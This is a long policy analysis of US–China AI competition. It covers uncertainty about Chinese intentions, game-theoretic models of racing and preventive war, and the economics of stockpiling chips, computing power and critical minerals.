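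He expects better spying to be of limited help. If research suddenly accelerates, analysts may not understand what is happening in time to act. The work is also spread across many companies and sites, with at least a dozen laboratories building leading models in the United States alone. A government that fears sabotage has reason to make its progress look slower than it is. An agent who gets close enough to a rival's laboratory to judge its progress can also steal its methods, so the rival can't tell monitoring from theft.

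Arnold thinks China can learn about American AI more easily than the United States can learn about Chinese AI, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and an open society offers spies more opportunities. But American analysts can download and examine the many models that Chinese companies release freely. If those companies stopped releasing their best models, the United States would lose one of its clearest views of Chinese progress, and it might reasonably ask why.

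Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that the race to superintelligence causes this problem, which would exist whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They add that MAIM includes proposals for inspections and for talks about what each side would tolerate. They also dispute that there would be little warning, arguing that most projections give months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and respond.

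The reply is somewhat persuasive as a defence of MAIM against its alternatives, since a state with no agreed rules would have the same bad information and fewer ways to check it. But it does little to reassure a government that has to choose a hedge now, because inspections don't yet exist and months of warning are useful only if analysts recognise the warning when it comes. Until governments can see more of what their rivals are doing, a measure that works even if the estimate is wrong is safer than one that depends on correctly judging what is happening inside a particular building.

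Some visible signs are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines several advantages that Americans often cite as proof that China is about to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China is supposed to have more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web text, and developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them feel safe enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, better measurements of the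 gap won't settle how much hedging is enough.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

Even a perfect measurement of Chinese models would not show what the Chinese government wants from them. Most specialists who have studied the question think it wants AI used throughout the economy and a chip industry that foreigners cannot cut off. Chan told the House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and Stokes found much the same for CNAS. The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers do not believe AGI is imminent. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and public offices, and robots are a main target of a new $138 billion national investment fund.

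Spending supports this reading. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, less than $18 billion a year. Its four main American counterparts planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026. Rendall and colleagues add that China has not yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. A government would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best work if it thought it was building a war-winning weapon.

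Other evidence, much of it recent, points the other way. Mint reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. When Anthropic released Mythos, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In July, Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, the ability that could set off an intelligence explosion. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". The one part of Chinese policy that Chan does compare to the Manhattan Project is the drive for chips, which any later dash for superintelligence would need.

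Most of this evidence shows that China is determined to catch up, but not that its government has decided to build superintelligence first. Tang's project belongs to one company, which also promised billions of dollars for safety research. American companies have similar ambitions, and few people would treat a speech by one of their founders as proof of US government policy. A state security minister can be expected to see rivalry everywhere. On the public evidence, Chinese policy in late 2026 is better described as a push for adoption and self-sufficiency.

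But that description could go out of date quickly. The chips, data centres and engineers that spread AI through factories could also support a concentrated national project, and a leadership that changed its mind would have no reason to announce it. Outsiders might see signs of the change, such as the state taking over computing power from competing companies, leading researchers ceasing to publish, or spending rising far beyond what customer demand could justify. A government hedging against a Chinese sprint can watch for these signs without assuming the sprint has begun.

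### Who benefits from the story of a race

Some of the loudest warnings about China come from people who would profit if governments believed them. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir, which also urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Wang also wrote the original MAIM proposal with Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay made the best-known case for a decisive lead, started an investment fund soon after publishing it. The fund invests mainly in energy, chip and data-centre companies and now reportedly manages over $1.5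 billion.

Other companies used the same story to resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned US senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article, so the two sources should not count as independent.

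The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and another research centre that Transformer describes as shaping the Biden administration's policy on China. Beijing also gains if Americans believe it isn't racing, because it wants Washington to lift the chip controls.

A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. Transformer accepts that some of those who warn about China are sincere, and a company that sells defence software may know more about foreign military AI than its critics do. In the 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and was wrong. But the refugee physicists who warned of a German bomb were also mistaken, and they had nothing to sell. Motives help an official decide how much weight to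 give a person's word, but not whether China has a secret training project.

The research on the AI race narrative is most useful as a warning against mistaking repetition for evidence. If an executive, a think tank and a senator all say that China is racing, they may be repeating the same few claims, and an official who counts them as three independent pieces of evidence will be too confident. Chip production figures and model tests depend less on anyone's sincerity, though people with a stake in the debate also choose which of them to publicise.

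## Testing whether a precaution makes both sides less safe

An official who can't tell whether a rival is racing still has to choose precautions, and those precautions may change what the rival does. Political scientists have studied this problem since the nuclear arms race. Their work explains why some precautions calm a rival while others give it a reason to attack, but it can't be used to measure the danger from China's AI.

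### When defence looks like attack

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain before the First World War. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary overlooked this threat to Germany. He complained that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

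Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. He asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether, with the forces both sides already have, it pays to strike first. Cheaper attack encourages arms races, and an advantage in striking first can turn a crisis into a war. In 1914 Europe's leaders believed that striking first paid, so each side hurried to mobilise before the other. The fighting soon showed that they were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory, and neither side's preparations would have given the other more reason to strike.

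It also matters whether a rival can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought this was impossible, because a weapon looks offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks it is sometimes possible. For example, strengthening missile silos lets a state retaliate more reliably but doesn't make it easier to attack. Less intuitively, he counts shelters for city populations as mainly offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation can attack more safely.

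The two scales combine into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't tell defence from attack | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | Each state alarms the others somewhat, but all can be fairly secure |
| Rivals can tell defence from attack | Peaceful states can show restraint, and an aggressor's preparations give warning, but aggression may succeed | Doubly stable: nobody needs offensive weapons, and anyone who buys them gives warning |

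Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to respond to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most disturbances on the Continent because the sea gave it time to react. Austria, by contrast, had strong neighbours on every side and claimed a right to interfere in their politics. Buffers such as reserves and backup systems give a state some of Britain's freedom to wait. But Jervis warns that a state's safety reassures others only if the state can't use it to threaten them, so a state that is safe because it can overpower everyone else will still frighten its neighbours.

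### Where AI falls on the two scales

Whether AI favours attack depends on the target, and AI projects themselves look vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, think a rival could sabotage one fairly easily, and the best time would be before the project succeeded. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather rely on mutual restraint and resilience than on threats of preventive war. A rival would gain less from attacking a project that could continue more of its work afterwards.

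For the survival of a nuclear-armed state, Jervis treats second-strike forces as the equivalent of a strong defence, and they remain so unless AI can reliably disarm a nuclear power. It is harder to tell whether attack or defence is stronger in computer networks, because AI helps both and the advantage depends on how quickly a network's owner makes repairs.

AI scores badly on the other scale. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable, and that states will use it throughout their armies and economies. An inspector who looked closely enough to rule out military use would also learn many secrets. They are more hopeful about spotting a project to build superintelligence, since it would need the largest data centres and would be separate from the rest of the economy until it succeeded. They accept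 that this could change if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less computing power. Their view may already be too hopeful, since companies use today's largest data centres to build products for sale.

AI in general is therefore close to the doubly dangerous corner of the table, except where nuclear deterrence protects a state. Particular precautions need not be close to it. For example, a hospital's plan for working without computers has no offensive use, even if fear of AI prompted it. Officials learn more by rating each measure on the two scales than by arguing over where AI as a whole belongs.

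Even a plainly defensive measure may not win a rival's trust. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has the advantage, even states with aggressive plans have reason to buy defences. So a state has to make large concessions to show its motives are peaceful. Montgomery concludes that a state can do this safely only if defence and attack look different and neither has the advantage.

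### Why a state might fight before its rival grows stronger

In Jervis's account, states often fight because they misread each other or fear that a peaceful neighbour will change its mind. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that war is possible even between rational states that understand each other perfectly. He starts from the premise that war wastes lives and money, so there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. If one state has an 80% chance of winning a war over a territory, both would do better if that state got about 80% of the territory without fighting.

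The two sides may fail to agree partly because each knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't explain its confidence without revealing its plans, and Russia would have had little reason to believe it. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney expects the same difficulty with AI, because outsiders can see so little of what a rival's systems can do. In "Racing Toward Clarity", a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve stability. More clarity would remove some reasons for war, but Delaney notes that a state that learned more about its rival's AI might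 also become more frightened.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a state can't bind itself to keep a bargain once breaking it becomes profitable. Fearon describes three versions:

- Striking first brings such an advantage that neither side can trust the other to wait.
- One side is growing stronger and can't promise not to demand more later.
- The states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, so each concession weakens the state that makes it in the next round.

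A deal on advanced chips would have the last problem, because the country that received the chips could use them to strengthen its position before the next negotiation.

Fearon gives an exact condition for the first problem. Peace can't be sustained if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined damage war would do to both sides, measured as a share of the prize. Suppose a state would win 65% of the time if it struck first but 40% if its rival did, and war would do each side damage worth a tenth of the prize. The difference is 0.25 and the combined damage is 0.2, so at least one side will want to attack however they divide the prize. Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

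Fearon considers preventive motives more common. In his account, the declining state may not expect an invasion, but it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He thinks the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to dictate terms, not because it feared an invasion of America. Powell (2006) argues that all three of Fearon's commitment problems share the same basic mechanism, in which power shifts so far and so fast that the declining side would rather fight now than depend on promises the other side will later have no reason to keep.

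Delaney thinks advanced AI makes this problem especially severe, because nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking its promises. A rival might welcome American superintelligence if the United States could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone. Delaney thinks a state that built superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. A reader who had also studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%. If it is that low, most rivals would have far less to fear from waiting.

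### A worked example

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever controls it. A is stronger now, but B's AI will give it the advantage next year. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize for good. The example uses these quantities:

- p1 is A's chance of winning a war this year, and p2 is its chance from next year on.
- cA and cB are what a war would cost each side per year.
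- d is the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year.

If A fights now, it can expect p1 − cA a year on average. If it waits, B can offer it the whole prize this year. From next year, B could expect 1 − p2 − cB from a war, so the most it would concede to avoid one is p2 + cB. This year counts for 1 − d of the total and all later years count for d. A therefore fights now if

p1 − cA > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cB).

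Let d be 0.9, p1 be 0.6 and both costs be 0.1. The table shows how the outcome changes with A's hedge and with the cost of war.

| Situation | A's chance next year | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has no hedge | 0.2 | 0.50 for A | 0.37 for A | A attacks |
| A has a buffer | 0.4 | 0.50 for A | 0.55 for A | A waits |
| A has no hedge, but war costs it 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 for A | 0.37 for A | A waits |
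| A's hedge would make it dominant | 0.9 | 0.30 for B | 0.28 for B | B attacks |

With the buffer, A will still be weaker next year than it is now, but it will be strong enough to get a tolerable deal, so it no longer needs a war. If A's hedge is too strong, B attacks before the hedge is ready. With these numbers, neither state has reason to attack as long as A's chance next year is between about 34% and 88%.

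The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in four equal yearly steps, B would do slightly better to wait, by 0.32 to 0.30. Caring more about the future can make A more likely to attack. With no hedge, A attacks only if it gives next year more than about 71% of the weight it gives this year. A leader who cared only about the present would take this year's generous offer and leave a successor to deal with B.

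So far we have assumed that A knows it is about to decline. Suppose instead that it might stay at 0.6. By attacking, A then gains 0.13 if its fear is correct but loses 0.23 if it is false, so an attack makes sense only if A is at least 64% sure that it will decline. If the damage to A from war were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would have to be 92% sure.

The example simplifies a great deal. Each state acts as one person who cares only about the average result. Both know the odds of victory, power shifts once, and no allies join in. The costs of war also continue every year, while Fearon counts them once. Most importantly, A gets the best terms B would accept. In Fearon's model the rising state sets the terms, which would make A much more willing to fight. A would then wait only if it had a chance of at least about 54% next year, so the buffer in the table would be too small. A war cost of 0.4 would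 no longer restrain A either, because B could use A's fear of war to demand everything.

A full nuclear war would do more harm than almost any prize could justify, so by this formula nuclear powers should never start one. But a state might hope to keep an attack small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government could judge that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres is less dangerous than letting a rival finish its superintelligence.

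The theory also doesn't explain why some rising states go to war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states won't go to war, since they gain by waiting. Yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak but rising. A government that reassures declining rivals may therefore still face danger from rising ones.

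### Two models of the race

The worked example treats B's rise as given, though B might slow down if it expected A to do the same. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models this choice. Two identical countries each either develop AGI at an ordinary pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. Exactly one gets there first, and each has an even chance if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below a half. Acceleration by either country does the same harm to both, for example by raising the risk of uncontrolled AI or war.

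The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (payoff for coming first − payoff for coming second) > shared cost.

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is greater than the gain, the countries face a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate alone but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

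Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. If two cautious countries are evenly matched, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Since first place is worth 60 more than second, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12.

| What the countries do | One country's payoff if the shared cost is 5 | Its payoff if the shared cost is 20 |
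|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 | 70 |
| Only this country accelerates | 77 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |
| Only the other accelerates | 53 | 38 |

Breaking a promise of restraint raises a country's payoff from 70 to 77 if the shared cost is 5, but lowers it to 62 if the cost is 20. The condition also suggests how buffers could help. If both countries made coming second worth 80 instead of 40, the gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting the shared cost, would fall to 4, so even a cost of 5 would be enough to make restraint stable.

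Neither country in this model can attack the other, but another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes sabotage in a model of the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Competition intensifies when Root adds "wonder weapons" that come from AGI, and again when Root adds the option of a pre-emptive strike. The prospects improve only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, uncontrolled AI and the spread of the technology to others. These could give both countries a reason to cooperate on keeping AGI from spreading.

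Repeated dealings often help rivals to cooperate, because each can punish cheating in the next round. Abraham and colleagues explain why this may not work for AGI. If both countries know which round is the last, neither has reason to hold back in it, so neither has reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain ending can support cooperation, but only if the threat of punishment remains, and AGI may end the game for good. Fearon makes a similar point about two gunslingers, where a promise to retaliate tomorrow is useless to someone who is shot today. In Root's model, repetition makes the rivalry worse.

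In the version of the RAND model where AGI could arrive in any round, restraint depends on what countries gain before it arrives. With a shared cost of 5, as before, the net gain from accelerating alone is 7. If each country picks one policy and keeps to it, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both will hold back as long as joint restraint brings at least 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, the difference has to be at least 7, and at 80% it has to be at least 28. A country that accelerates will probably have better products to sell before AGI arrives, so joint restraint may have no such advantage. If it does, an agreement will be easiest to keep while both sides think AGI is still some way off.

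Both countries in the RAND model also have the same view of the benefits and dangers. In practice, their views could differ. If Washington thinks it faces a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing thinks it faces a coordination game, Beijing will accelerate as soon as it understands what Washington believes.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and care most about survival. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and have reason to attack the project.

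Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger and find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its project, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the two countries would be so close that neither could spare time for safety. Chinese spying leaves the United States no better off, because the American lead shrinks if spies can steal the research, and China has more reason to use force if they can't.

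A state that escaped attack would still have to control its AI. The AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly to overwhelm every rival before any of them caught up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even an obedient superintelligence could endanger American democracy, because the few people who commanded it could use it to overpower the rest of the country as well as foreign armies.

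Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This is why they think inspections could prevent a race even if far from perfect.

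That figure depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back alone. If a government valued falling under a rival's control at −8 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 53% confident in the rival's restraint. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing makes sense. In that case, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which would be just as bad for America as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would then build it.

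According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the disagreement behind these calculations is over whether a state does best by racing while its rival holds back. Supporters of racing think it does, which produces a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the risk of catastrophe makes joint restraint better, even for the likely winner. They accept that a state might be right to race against an opponent certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

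The argument that racing defeats itself is persuasive against people who expect a decisive military advantage and ignore how a rival with the same expectation would respond. It is much less persuasive against a country that wants better AI for its factories and hospitals. Katzke and Futerman say explicitly that a state can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Their argument also doesn't show that states will hold back, since two governments could agree that a race would be terrible and still race because each doubted that the other would hold back.

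### Four tests for a precaution

This reasoning leads to four questions that an official can ask about any proposed hedge:

1. Does the measure help if the fear is true?
2. What does it cost if the fear is false?
3. Can the rival see that it is defensive?
4. Does it give anyone a reason to act sooner?

A measure helps if it leaves the state better off after the rival pulls ahead, as the buffer did when it raised A's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.4. Officials need to say which loss they fear, because a measure that protects against one may be useless against another. A stockpile of chips could keep a country's AI industry running through an embargo, but it wouldn't stop a cyberattack on the power grid.

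A precaution taken on a false alarm wastes money and staff time, may prompt the rival to respond, and can be hard to reverse. Kennedy, for example, kept building missiles after satellites had shown that the Soviet lead didn't exist. Officials can limit the harm by choosing precautions that would be useful anyway, such as reliable backup power, or by setting a date on which a programme ends unless someone makes the case for it again.

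A rival judges whether a measure is defensive by what it can observe, which may not include the state's real intentions. A government that secretly builds a harmless reserve may frighten its rival more than one that publishes the reserve's size and purpose. Openness has limits, since a list of every backup site would help an attacker. The official should also ask what the measure would allow the state to do under a more aggressive leader, because the rival will ask that too.

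A hedge can give several parties a reason to act sooner. The rival may attack before the hedge is complete, as B did when A was about to become dominant. The state that owns the hedge may also feel rushed. If it has found a secret way into a rival's data centre, for example, it may want to use it before the rival repairs the flaw. A government that announces a future ban on chip exports gives every customer, including companies and smaller countries, a reason to buy now. Measures that grow gradually and have no deadline usually create less pressure to act early.

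An official can't simply add up the answers, because a measure that would not help isn't worth taking, however cheap and harmless it is. Among measures that would help, the standard of evidence should rise with the harm a mistake would do. A government can reasonably buy spare generators on suspicion alone, since it will probably find a use for them, but it needs stronger evidence for a measure that could give someone a reason to attack.

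## Stockpiling chips, computing power and materials

A state can't attack anyone with stockpiled chips or metals, but it could train a leading model with enough chips. Chips also become outdated quickly. Chinese companies have spent years buying hardware ahead of American export rules, so their experience is the best evidence of how much time a stockpile provides.

### What Chinese companies stored and how long it lasted

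Huawei, which makes phones, telecoms equipment and AI chips, began stockpiling early. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and by the end of that year its inventories had grown by 73%, to about $24 billion. In September 2020 a stricter rule stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chip designs. Huawei rationed the advanced phone processors it had stored, and they lasted about two years. The market research firm Counterpoint found that they had run out by the third quarter of 2022, about a year before Huawei's next advanced processor, made in a Chinese factory, appeared in August 2023.

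Chinese companies also bought the machines that make chips. According to the industry association SEMI, Chinese spending on them rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. Much of this was ordinary expansion, but some buyers were trying to beat a deadline. In December 2023, just before Dutch export licensing took full effect, China imported about $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. That was roughly ten times as much as in December 2022. Machines are much better to stockpile than chips because, with spare parts and repairs, they can make new chips for many years.

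AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were hoarding this memory, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of that year. The United States restricted sales to China that December. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that China had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and expected the supply to run out around the end of 2025. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next AI chips would use its own memory. If the estimate is right, the stock lasted about a year after the restrictions, roughly until Huawei had a substitute.

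Large chip orders don't always lead to large stockpiles. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million advanced American chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Washington approved about a quarter of them, and in July an official told Congress that very few had arrived. An analyst who counted the requests as chips in China's stockpile would have overestimated it by millions.

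### The $9 billion plan for American spy agencies

US intelligence agencies have also been short of advanced chips. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy more for them, according to a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The agencies do secret work on networks separated from the public internet. Those networks had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, so the CIA and the National Security Agency had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT. Part of the money was for data centres with the electricity and liquid cooling that these chips need. Officials also began moving $800 million from other programmes to get some computing power sooner.

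Congress had not publicly approved the $9 billion by early December. In June the White House sent it an emergency request for $87.6 billion, mostly for the war with Iran. This included $12.1 billion for classified programmes, which could include chips (Associated Press, *White House seeks $87.6B from Congress for Iran war costs*, 2026). Lackey found nothing set aside for AI software, but works for a company that sells it (*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, 2026). Republicans then tried to pass up to $73 billion of war funding without Democratic votes, but their plan stalled in the Senate in a dispute over a voting bill (CBS News, *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*).

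Congress instead kept the government running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Extensions of such laws normally don't fund new programmes. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*, describes the exceptions the White House wanted in November, including missile defence, submarines and a new battleship, but mentions no AI chips. One congressman expects the stopgap to continue into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*.

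Outsiders can't rule out secret approval of the chip plan, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts its spending recommendations in a classified annex. According to the report, the administration publicly requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence in 2027, and the chip plan would equal about 11% of that.

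Even with the money, the agencies would wait a long time, because cloud companies can't quickly convert ordinary data centres to secret work. The plan also wouldn't create much of a reserve, because the agencies are already short of computing power and would start using the chips at once.

Four days after the New York Times story, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress asking for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government could use whenever it needed to run the best models (Lehane, 2026). His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely when it became available because the laboratory already had the Venado supercomputer. OpenAI would probably sell more to a government with more computing power, but Lehane's basic point is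 sound because models improve within months, while data centres take much longer to build.

### Computing power on call

A government can also arrange in advance to borrow computers. The United States organized such lending with little preparation in March 2020, when companies, universities and government laboratories began lending their supercomputers to researchers studying Covid-19. The group grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) sets out a plan to make such lending routine, modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines agree to provide aircraft to the military in an emergency. The military has called on those aircraft three times, most recently for the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021.

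Under the plan, the government would pay for computing centres to install about 20% more capacity than they normally needed. Scientists would use the extra machines in ordinary times, and in an emergency each centre would hand over a much larger share of its system. The council estimated that a programme office and shared software would cost another $4 million a year. It also wanted at least one exercise a year and rules for when an emergency began and ended. The Covid-19 effort had delayed other research and overworked the people who ran it.

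The reserve has made little progress. A small pilot office brings together the Defense Department, the Energy Department and several science agencies. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists two activities for the office, a tabletop exercise with a report from December 2024 and a workshop in March 2025. The 2021 plan was mainly for scientists responding to disasters, and it did not settle how the reserve would handle secret military work.

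In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (QOSHE, 2026), Katherine Carroll, a major in the US Space Force, opposes filling secret data centres with chips for a future war, because the chips would sit idle between crises and the military would compete with commercial buyers for scarce supplies. She would rather the military ran secret work in commercial data centres during defined emergencies, with software to keep its data separate. Current rules forbid this, and foreign nationals may work in those centres. Carroll accepts that the software could fail, but thinks the risk may be worth taking if it means retraining an important model in days instead of weeks.

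Her plan would make far more chips available than any reserve the government could afford. It would work only if the government tested the software and signed the contracts before a crisis. The data centres would also have to survive it, and an enemy planning a war would have good reason to attack them.

### Why chips are not like oil

Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but acknowledges differences. Congress created the petroleum reserve in 1975, after Arab producers cut off oil to the United States. It can hold about 700 million barrels in salt caverns along the Gulf of Mexico. Oil stored there in 1985 would still be useful today.

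Stockpiled chips quickly lose value relative to the needs of leading training runs. If a government stores enough chips to do 40% of the computing in a leading run, and the largest runs grow fourfold each year, those chips could do 10% of the computing in a leading run after one year and 2.5% after two. Epoch AI has measured faster growth, about fivefold a year, in the computing used to train leading language models since 2020.

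| Age of the reserve | Share of a leading run, fourfold growth | Share of a leading run, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| New | 40% | 40% |
| 1 year | 10% | 8% |
| 2 years | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 years | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lehane says the government's computing power must be "refreshable", which would be expensive. Suppose the original reserve cost $9 billion, the computing power used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year, and each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year. To keep the reserve at 40% of what a leading run uses, the government would have to spend about $26 billion the next year and $92 billion the year after. The real bill might be somewhat smaller, because developers achieve part of the growth by training for longer. But even the richest governments would struggle to keep up for long.

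The table is too pessimistic for a state that doesn't need the best model. If better training methods keep doubling every six months what the same chips can achieve, a reserve that could do 40% of today's leading run could train a model as good as today's best after about eight months, provided its owner knew the new methods. That might be enough for a ministry that wanted to keep an ordinary system working through an embargo. Old chips can also run some new models. Anthropic's Mythos runs on the generation before Grace Blackwell, though less efficiently, but the newest versions of ChatGPT don't run on those chips.

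The comparison with oil is also weak because data centres don't use up chips the way cars burn oil. A country with no oil reserve soon runs short of fuel when imports stop. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped the supply of advanced chips tomorrow, nearly every AI system now running would still be running a month later. The country would be unable to expand its computing power, and over several years it would lose chips to breakdowns. A state therefore has little reason to keep working chips in storage. It can use them now and decide in advance which users will have to give them up in an emergency.

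### Minerals and spare parts

Metals keep much better than chips, and China has shown that it will restrict them. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced limits on memory-chip exports to China, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium goes into radar and power electronics, and China produces nearly all of the world's new supply. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The following month Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets. Beijing suspended the ban on the three metals that November, but by then American officials were buying reserves.

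A 2025 law gave $2 billion to the National Defense Stockpile, which the US military keeps for wartime. In February 2026 President Trump announced Project Vault, a separate reserve of about $12 billion for civilian manufacturers, with a $10 billion loan from the government's export bank.

Some of these materials are cheap to stockpile. American manufacturers use roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost about $20 million, or roughly 0.2% of the intelligence agencies' chip plan. Gallium doesn't become obsolete as chips do, and if the embargo never comes, the government can sell it, perhaps at a loss.

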